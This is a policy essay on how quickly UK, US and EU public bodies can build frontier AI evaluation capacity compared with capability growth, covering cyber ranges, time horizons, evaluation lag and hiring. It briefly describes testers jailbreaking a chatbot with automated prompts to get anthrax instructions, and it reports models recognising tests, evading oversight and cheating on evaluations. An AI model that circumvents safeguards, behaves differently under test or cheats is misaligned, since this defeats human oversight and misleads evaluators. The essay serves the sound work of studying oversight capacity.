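# How fast public regulators can acquire frontier AI evaluation skills compared with capability growth

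## What frontier evaluation is and who does it

Frontier AI evaluation is the structured testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, to find out what they can do, how they behave and how well their built-in safeguards work. The companies that build the models do most of this testing. Since late 2023 governments have done some too, through new public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Without these bodies, officials deciding how to respond to a model that can break into computer networks would have to rely largely on what its developer told them. But the models improve within months, and a public body has to hire people, obtain computing time and build tests before it can learn anything useful.

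Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities. The tester picks a field where a model could do harm, such as hacking or chemistry, and tries to find the most the model can do in it. In April 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench, a set of tasks for detecting early signs that an AI system could copy itself without help.

In safeguard evaluations, testers try to get a model to comply with harmful requests that its developer has trained it to refuse. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was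 then OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI passes such findings to the developers, who try to fix the weaknesses.

Behaviour is harder to measure. Testers want to know what a model does when nobody is steering it towards harm, such as whether it acts as its developer intended or tries to evade oversight. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists both among its research areas. It also studies the problem that a model may recognise a test and act differently during it, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than it looks.

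One test can cover more than one of these. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. It measures how much a model could help a novice and whether the model's safeguards respond sensibly to ambiguous questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models typically got half the questions right, and the best reached about 67%. They also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous.

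### Following one cyber evaluation

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. Six days later the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Turning a concern about hacking into a published finding takes several kinds of work, and few people can do all of them.

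Security specialists who know how real intrusions unfold first have to decide which attack to imitate, and this is easy to do badly. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that existing cyber evaluations were ad hoc and lacked systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack. They proposed examining the whole attack chain to find the parts that no test covered.

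AISI uses two formats, capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each task tests one skill. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must combine many skills. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of the network.

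Engineers then have to build the range, which needs several virtual machines, connections between them and weaknesses planted in the right places. The model also needs an attacker's tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set-up in which these included the software from Kali Linux, an operating system that professional security testers use. The engineers must also isolate the environment so that the model cannot reach real systems, and AISI publishes free software for this, the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit. The work takes ordinary servers and a lot of skilled labour, but hardly any AI computing.

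A score means little without some idea of how hard the task is, so evaluators work out how long it would take a person. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. For its narrower tasks, AISI timed human experts on over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Experts' time is expensive, and the estimates could be too high or too low.

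The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A language model only produces text, so to attack a network it needs a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results so the model can choose what to try next. On long runs, the scaffold also has to condense the record of earlier work to fit within the amount of text the model can process at once. Writing a good scaffold requires machine-learning engineers who know how the model being tested behaves.

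Elicitation also uses most of the AI computing in an evaluation. Evaluators measure this computing in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the range, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Ten such attempts can use up to a billion tokens to test one model on one range. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security company Irregular, reports that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. An evaluator who uses too few tokens will underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model. AISI sometimes accepts an underestimate so that it can compare new models with old ones. On its narrow tasks, it caps runs at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, and it acknowledges that the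 resulting figures are too low.

Evaluators score a capture-the-flag task by whether the model retrieves the flag. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On the range, evaluators count steps and group them into nine milestones, so a partial attack earns a partial score. They also repeat the run, because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

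Somebody with security knowledge then has to examine the runs, because a score alone can mislead. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so the failure is poor evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

The last step is a written judgement, which takes no computing and is probably the easiest step to get wrong. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could, without human help, attack at least small and weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because its test ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The judgement also applied to only one version of the model. By May AISI had tested a newer version, which completed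 The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

### The public bodies

AISI was the first of its kind. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress security threats such as weapons and cyber-attacks. In July 2026 it moved from the science and technology department, which the government was abolishing, to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. AISI tests models before and after release, studies how to make them safer and advises the government. It has no regulatory power, so it tests by agreement with developers and cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

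The United States created an AI Safety Institute around the time of the same summit, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The institute has since changed its name twice. NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which has caused some confusion among them (Giella, 2026). By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

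According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's role is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, and has tested several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Like AISI, it cannot compel developers to do anything. It also has an explicit duty, unusual for a testing laboratory and not shared by AISI, to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

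CAISSI's current state is hard to judge from outside. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre may well still be testing without making the results public.

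The European Commission established its AI Office in January 2024, some months before the EU's AI Act came into force, and gave it the job of supervising general-purpose models under that law. *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, lists the office's powers to request evaluations of a model, issue warnings and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The office is the sole authority for these models across the EU, while national market surveillance authorities check AI systems on their own markets. It also conducts and commissions research on AI risks, so it is meant to have some evaluation skill of its own.

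Other governments have mostly followed the British example. In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, leaders agreed to link their institutes in a network whose members include Japan, Singapore, Canada and Australia. India has since formed an institute too. Australia joined the network well before it had much to contribute, and opened its own centre only in 2026, after AISI's chief technology officer visited to advise. The bodies in these five countries do research and testing, like AISI, and none is a regulator.

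### The company teams

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have teams that evaluate their own models. For example, Rodriguez, Popa and their co-authors were all at Google DeepMind when they wrote their framework for cyber evaluation. Company teams have access to a model before anyone outside does, and can test it during training.

The public learns the results mostly through system cards, which developers publish with new models. A system card sets out which tests the developer ran, how the model scored and why the developer thought it acceptable to release. Google DeepMind calls its version a model card. A card can be long and detailed and may include findings from outside testers, but the developer writes it and decides what goes in.

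The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they have chosen. AISI's results on Mythos Preview came from a government-employed team, although Anthropic chose to give that team access.

The reaction to Mythos Preview shows what an outside measurement can add. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and that some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. AISI had run both models on the same network with the same token limit. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed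 it in 6 of 10. With ten attempts each, that gap could easily be chance, so the sceptics had a point about the ranking. But the first Mythos Preview result had already shown, without anyone having to trust Anthropic, that a model could carry out the whole attack.

### Measuring, judging and enforcing

People often use "testing" to cover three jobs that need different skills and legal powers. One is measuring a model, as AISI did with Mythos Preview, which produces a finding such as 22 steps out of 32.

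Judging a safety case is a broader task. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. For a model with strong hacking skills, the argument might be that the model can attack weak networks, but only vetted customers will have it and monitoring will catch most misuse, so the remaining risk is acceptable. A range result is evidence only about the first of those claims. An assessor also has to ask how good the vetting is, how much the monitoring misses and whether the company's own testers tried hard enough. Much of the evidence on these questions is held inside the company. AISI said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,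 calls for global action* (2026). If that is right, a competent assessor would have to send quite a few safety cases back to developers.

Enforcing a rule takes legal authority, along with lawyers and investigators who can build a case that survives a challenge. Of the public bodies discussed here, only the AI Office can do this. It can request evaluations instead of running every test itself, and governments can also have tests built for them. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could produce more tests like DualChem in any field the government cared about, leaving the analysis and policy decisions to officials. Scale would profit from that arrangement, but DualChem suggests that a public body can obtain a test without writing every question in-house. The analysis is harder to outsource. An enforcement office whose staff cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a careless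 one could still fine a developer for missing a deadline, but it would struggle to show that the evaluation it received was inadequate.

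## How fast capability grows and how the public lag is measured

Whether a public testing body keeps up depends on how fast it works and how fast the models improve. Estimates of model growth come mainly from AISI, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and the research group Epoch AI. All show fast growth, but published doubling times range from less than four months to eight, and a new test will stay useful for much less time if the shorter figure is right.

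### Growth in the length of tasks

AISI and METR both track time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because they found it unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant in the real world.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It estimates the length where it has no reliable timings. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length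 at which the predicted chance is 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs.

AISI applied the same idea to hacking. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. That implied a doubling roughly every eight months, which AISI described as an upper bound on the doubling time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and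 AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The 4.7-month doubling time is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also ran the calculation on METR's software data from the same period and got 4.2 months. The older eight-month figure uses data going back to 2023, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of starting date.

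The measured growth rate also depends on how much computing the tester allows. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that for models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at the 2.5 million AISI had used before. If the whole trend steepened that much, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about three. The horizon at the frontier changes even more, rising from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget goes up. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low cap holds them back more than it does older ones.

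*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November 2026, which update its measurements with a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

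The same update shows what time horizons miss, since they mostly use tasks that a computer can mark. METR added some tasks that require judgement, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of those evaluations useful. This is relevant to regulators who hope that models will soon design their tests.

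Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons derived from benchmarks with data on how AI performs in OpenAI's and Google's own work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam had to convert scores from another index into METR horizons to get these ratios, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain away entirely, and it is a good reason not to read a week-long horizon as a week of a real employee's work. The gap is less reassuring for test builders, because a test stops being useful once models can pass it, whether or not they can also do messier work outside it.

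AISI's cyber horizon has a similar limit, since nobody defends the systems in its tasks. Several of AISI's other fields have no time horizon. On biology questions, for example, AISI compares models with PhD holders, who score about 38%. Models passed that baseline in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%, but a test score cannot keep doubling because it stops at 100%. Stronger safeguards also make testing harder. For certain kinds of harmful request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart.

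### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that gives each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a capability, choosing the values that best match the scores. Epoch AI can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, provided results from other models link the tests they did take. The index can also keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as someone adds harder ones.

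In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The autumn models then scored above that trend. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. That five-point gain equals about four months' growth at the earlier rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2's score soon afterwards.

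Points on this index are hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. If that is right, 14 points this year may not be the same improvement as 14 points last year, and "above trend" partly reflects how the scale works. The same objection applies to time horizons, although non-specialists can at least understand their units.

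The index also averages over many skills, while a security agency mostly cares about a few. A model could gain five points without getting better at chemistry. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Hacking is largely similar, since an exploit either works or fails. The fast doubling times are therefore more plausible for cyber evaluation than, for example, for judging how persuasive a model is.

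### Three kinds of lag

"Government is behind" can mean several things, and a body can fix one without touching the others.

Release lag is the time between a model's release and the first result on it from a public body. It depends on when testers get access, how many models are waiting and how quickly the body can write up and clear its findings. AISI and NIST keep public lists of their evaluations, and the lags below compare those lists with the models' release dates. CAISSI published its results below under its earlier names, the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI.

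| Model | Release | First result from the body named | Release lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | AISI and CAISSI, 19 November 2024 | 4 weeks |
| OpenAI o1 | 5 December 2024 | AISI and CAISSI, 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | CAISSI, 30 September 2025 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | CAISSI, 30 September 2025 | About 6 weeks |
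| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (announced only) | AISI, 13 April 2026 | 6 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Late April 2026 | AISI, between 28 April and 5 May 2026 | Under 2 weeks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April 2026 | CAISSI, 1 May 2026 | Under 2 weeks |

The recent lags are short. METR, which many regard as the leader in this kind of testing, added an early version of Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page on 8 May 2026, a month after the announcement and more than three weeks after AISI's result. METR allows at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation, so an evaluator without early access would struggle to match AISI's six-day lag.

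Limited access to models does not explain all of the lag. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so the American centre could have downloaded it on the first day, but it published its findings on several DeepSeek models together in September. The centre changed its name and mission during that period, which may have contributed to the delay.

For the first two models in the table, the lag overstates how late the government was. AISI and its American counterpart tested both models before release and published their results afterwards, so officials could have known the results before the public did.

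In other ways, the table makes the public bodies look faster than they are. It includes only models with a published result, and for a model that never gets one, the release lag has no end. By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems but had published separate results on only a few. A first result may also cover only one field. AISI's early posts on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about hacking and did not show how much either model could help someone make a weapon. Both bodies have published more since then. In July 2026 they released a joint preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and in September AISI published findings on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated attacks.

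One way to judge whether a lag of a week or two matters is to compare it with the time before similar abilities appear in a model that anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A two-week public lag leaves banks and hospitals most of that time to fix their software, while an eight-month lag would use up all of it.

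Test lag is the time during which public tests are too easy or too narrow to show what current models can do. A body can have a test lag even if it publishes within days. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite on every attempt, even with the low token cap. The longest takes a person 12 hours. AISI could tell that the model had passed that level, but not by how much. AISI's cyber ranges were harder and still gave useful information, so the test lag applied to the narrow suite but not to the ranges.

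METR has had the same trouble. On 8 May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it released a harder set on 20 November. For about six months, then, one of the best-known evaluators could not reliably measure the strongest models on its main test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on a separate suite of 37 benchmarks, which models answer without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of them, up from 4 that GPT-5.5 had saturated.

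Knowledge lag is the time between a developer learning something relevant to safety about its models and a public body learning it. It is the hardest lag to measure, because outsiders rarely know when the developer found out. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, under an agreement with Anthropic, and they became public with the model's system card on 9 November. A government that relied on the card would have learnt of them 47 days after METR did. This is a rough minimum for the lag, because Anthropic presumably knew most of it before METR did.

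Better tests would not have closed that gap. METR relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and some of what they covered, such as how much the company's own research had sped up, cannot be learned by testing a model through its public interface. A regulator with strong powers to demand documents could therefore have a short knowledge lag with hardly any tests of its own. Laboratories such as AISI lack those powers, so even with excellent tests they could learn about an internal model only when the developer chose to mention it.

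### How long a test suite lasts

A simple formula connects growth rates to test lag:

months left = d × log2(H/h)

Here d is the doubling time in months, H is the length of the longest task in the suite, and h is the current time horizon. The horizon must double log2(H/h) times to reach H, so multiplying that number by d gives the months left.

Suppose the suite's longest task takes a person 32 hours and the current horizon is 4 hours. The horizon must double three times to reach 32 hours. The suite therefore lasts 13.5 months if the doubling time is 4.5 months, which is close to AISI's February estimate, and 24 months if the doubling time is 8 months.

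Models keep improving while engineers build the suite. If building it takes 9 months, the suite has 4.5 useful months left in the fast case and 15 in the slow one. The growth rate is not quite twice as high in the fast case, but the remaining useful life is more than two thirds shorter. A body that planned around the eight-month figure from December 2025 could therefore find its new tests nearly obsolete by the time they are ready.

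Doubling H, the length of the longest task, extends a suite's useful life by only one doubling time, or 4.5 months in the fast case. For the suite to stay useful for the full 15 months despite fast growth, its longest task would have to be about 160 hours, or four working weeks, instead of 32 hours. By METR's latest software figures, the 32-hour suite would already be out of date. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, a suite would need tasks of around 540 hours, more than three months of full-time work, to last another 13.5 months.

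The formula makes several assumptions, and some of them fail in ways that matter.

This calculation assumes that H and h come from comparable tests. With AISI's horizon of roughly 2 hours at the low token budget and a 4.5-month doubling time, the 32-hour suite appears to have 18 months left. With the 14-hour horizon from the higher budget, it appears to have a little over 5. The higher budget also makes growth look faster, which would shorten the estimate further. A planner who measured h at the low budget but ran the finished suite at the higher one would therefore overestimate how long the suite would last.

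The human times behind both numbers are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the people METR timed were all slower than true experts, H and h are too long by the same factor, so the error cancels in their ratio. It does not cancel when a body takes h from an old suite and H from a new one with different people, as planning a replacement usually involves. At a 4.5-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals more than five months of growth.

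Another assumption is that every doubling of task length is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 4-to-32-hour example is outside the 2-to-30-minute range, which is reassuring. But AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, so if its cyber tasks behave like METR's, part of the recent fast growth may come from models crossing this easier range.

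Progress also comes in jumps, because new models are released at intervals. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That is 1.3 doublings in one release, or over 40% of the life of the suite in the example. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

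As that interval suggests, the most serious practical weakness is that a suite becomes imprecise before the horizon reaches its longest task. Few tasks are near that length, and often nobody has timed a person on them. AISI had six cyber tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the suite it released that January. If a suite stops giving usable estimates when the horizon reaches half the length of its longest task, it loses one doubling time of useful life, which reduces the 4.5 useful months in the fast case to zero. A suite can also stay useful slightly longer than the formula implies, because a model whose 50% horizon equals the longest task still fails that task half the time. I expect the early loss of precision to be the larger effect for most current suites.

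 The wide intervals that METR and AISI already report suggest as much.

Finally, the evaluator has to be able to tell whether the model really did the task. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a range from 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure to more than 270 hours if it counts as success. At a 4.5-month doubling time, a 32-hour suite would be long enough for nearly seven more months under the first rule, but would have become too short long ago under the second. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so public bodies also have to decide how to score it.

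## Hiring evaluators: pay, procedure and turnover

Test suites stop being useful within months, so a public body needs people who can keep building new ones. Those people could earn far more at the companies whose models they would test. AISI has still hired over 100 technical staff, while the AI Office has struggled to fill senior posts and CAISI to keep a director. Pay explains less of this difference than one might expect.

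### From advert to first day

Ordinary civil service rules make it hard to hire an AI researcher, so a public body first needs permission to work around them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has that permission, and its *Expression of Interest* notice for technical roles puts those roles outside the civil service's pay framework for digital staff and adds a "technical allowance" to the normal salary.

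American agencies normally have to rank job candidates by rigid rules, but "direct-hire authority" lets them skip most of those rules. The federal personnel office has approved it for technical AI jobs through 2028. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, blames the rules for long delays but thinks attracting suitable candidates is the harder problem.

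The AI Office has less freedom. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that it could hire only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Hiring took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had been appointed when enforcement was about to begin in August 2026. Filling the post took at least nine months and perhaps as many as twenty.

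Applicants for technical roles at AISI send a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills tests, such as a take-home coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. The best-documented timing is for the post of director, which AISI advertised in early June 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported on 21 August that Henry de Zoete had the job. Those 11 weeks covered a written application, a take-home task, a session with staff and a panel interview. De Zoete had already advised the government on AI and helped set up AISI, so hiring an outsider might have taken longer.

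Before starting at AISI, recruits must undergo a criminal record check and a baseline check of their identity and background. AISI also strongly prefers technical staff who are eligible for counter-terrorism clearance. It hires almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsors visas, but according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, the counter-terrorism check and the next level up usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to London for two years could therefore leave at about the time they first qualify. Not every role needs clearance, but the residence requirements limit how much foreign recruits can help with work that uses secret intelligence.

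CAISI appears to recruit from a smaller pool. According to Longterm Wiki, which draws on the centre's recruitment page, staff must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. If this second-hand account is right, CAISI cannot hire anyone from Britain. AISI can hire Americans, such as Xander Davies, 25, who leads its safeguard testing.

A successful candidate may not start straight away. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join AISI in December 2023 and started in April 2024, although Irving spent some of that time travelling with family. If the whole process takes five months and AISI's cyber time horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon will have slightly more than doubled by the recruit's first day.

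### What the posts pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, pay consists of £74,605 in base salary and a £70,395 allowance, so almost half of it depends on the exemption from normal rules. AISI also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, but nothing on the allowance. Its *Director AISI* advert offered £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior researcher may earn more than the director.

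| Employer | Yearly pay | Exceptions and extras |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000) | Pension contribution on base salary |
| US government, General Schedule (2025) | Up to $195,200 | Up to $250,600 with awards and bonuses |
| AI Office, posts advertised by autumn 2025 | $55,000–$120,000 | Very low tax |
| AI companies, median software engineer | Over $500,000 | Much higher for top researchers |

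The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal employees, has almost exactly the same ceiling as AISI's pay at the May 2026 exchange rate. American agencies can also pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the personnel office, as long as the total stays under $250,600. The personnel office could let certain AI posts exceed that limit. On paper, the US government can therefore pay an evaluator more than AISI can. CAISI may not use all of these exceptions, and $195,000 buys less in San Francisco than in many places, but a low legal ceiling is not a good explanation for AISI's greater success in recruiting.

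Pay better explains the AI Office's difficulties. Its salaries are well below AISI's, although low tax narrows the gap. Rigid EU pay scales also leave managers little room to improve an offer. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector.

None of the three can match the companies' pay. The $500,000 median is based on self-reported pay for software engineers in general, so a company evaluator might earn more or less. Technical staff at the top companies can get packages worth over a million dollars a year, and a few have received hundreds of millions. An extra £20,000 from the Treasury would make little difference to someone with such an offer, but it might matter to a junior engineer choosing between AISI and a university.

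### Comparing headcounts

Published figures for AISI's size appear to conflict. According to Transformer, AISI put its staff at around 250 in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. In May 2026, The Star reported roughly 100 employees. A few weeks later, AISI's director advert listed approximately 200 staff, over 100 of them technical.

The figure of 100 is probably the technical staff alone. If the figures of 250 and 200 are both right, AISI lost about 60 non-technical staff in ten months while its technical team grew slightly. This is possible, but AISI said it grew rapidly in that period, so the larger figure may include contractors or people on loan. The best current estimate is about 200 staff in total, of whom a little over 100 are technical.

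The technical staff figures go back far enough to calculate a doubling time, which is the number of months between two dates divided by log2(later staff/earlier staff). The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gives the starting point, when the science department employed one AI researcher, and the figure for May 2024. The February figure is from *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), a progress report by the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth.

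| Date | Technical staff | Doubling time since the previous figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | 1 | – |
| February 2024 | 23 | 1.8 months |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | 9 months |
| August 2025 | About 90 | 9.5 months |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | Up to 5.5 years |

The first doubling time means little because it starts from one person. Going by the next two, AISI's technical team doubled about every nine months between February 2024 and August 2025. Hogarth's target was 50 to 60 researchers by the end of 2024. AISI probably came close, since steady growth between the May 2024 and August 2025 figures would have given it about 50.

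The team has grown much more slowly since August 2025 than before, and far more slowly than the models' time horizons, even allowing for two uncertainties in the figures. "Over 100" is vague, and if it meant 120, the last doubling time would be two years instead of five and a half. The early figures are also for "researchers", while the later ones are for "technical staff", which may be a wider category.

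One good cyber range can test every new model for a while, so a public body doesn't need to double its staff every time the models' time horizon doubles. But if each test suite lasts half as long as the one before, the same team has to build suites twice as fast. AISI's team is hardly growing, so it will need better tools or outside help to do that.

The AI Office has also been growing, but from a lower base and more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to hire 35 more by the end of the year. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that it had more than 140. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The whole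 unit is less than half the size of AISI's technical team.

The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit do most of the enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. Together they had 71 people in August 2026, so the compliance unit probably has about 30. The Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two in 2027, which would bring the total to around 111 if it fills them all and nobody leaves. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that these units needed at least 200 people.

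CAISI is smaller still. ABC News describes it as tiny and puts its allocation at $10 million a year. That would pay 51 people at the top General Schedule rate, with nothing left for pensions, offices or computing. CAISI could have more people if some were on lower salaries or on loan from other agencies, but its team is unlikely to be close to the size of AISI's. It was still looking for people in March 2026, according to *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026).

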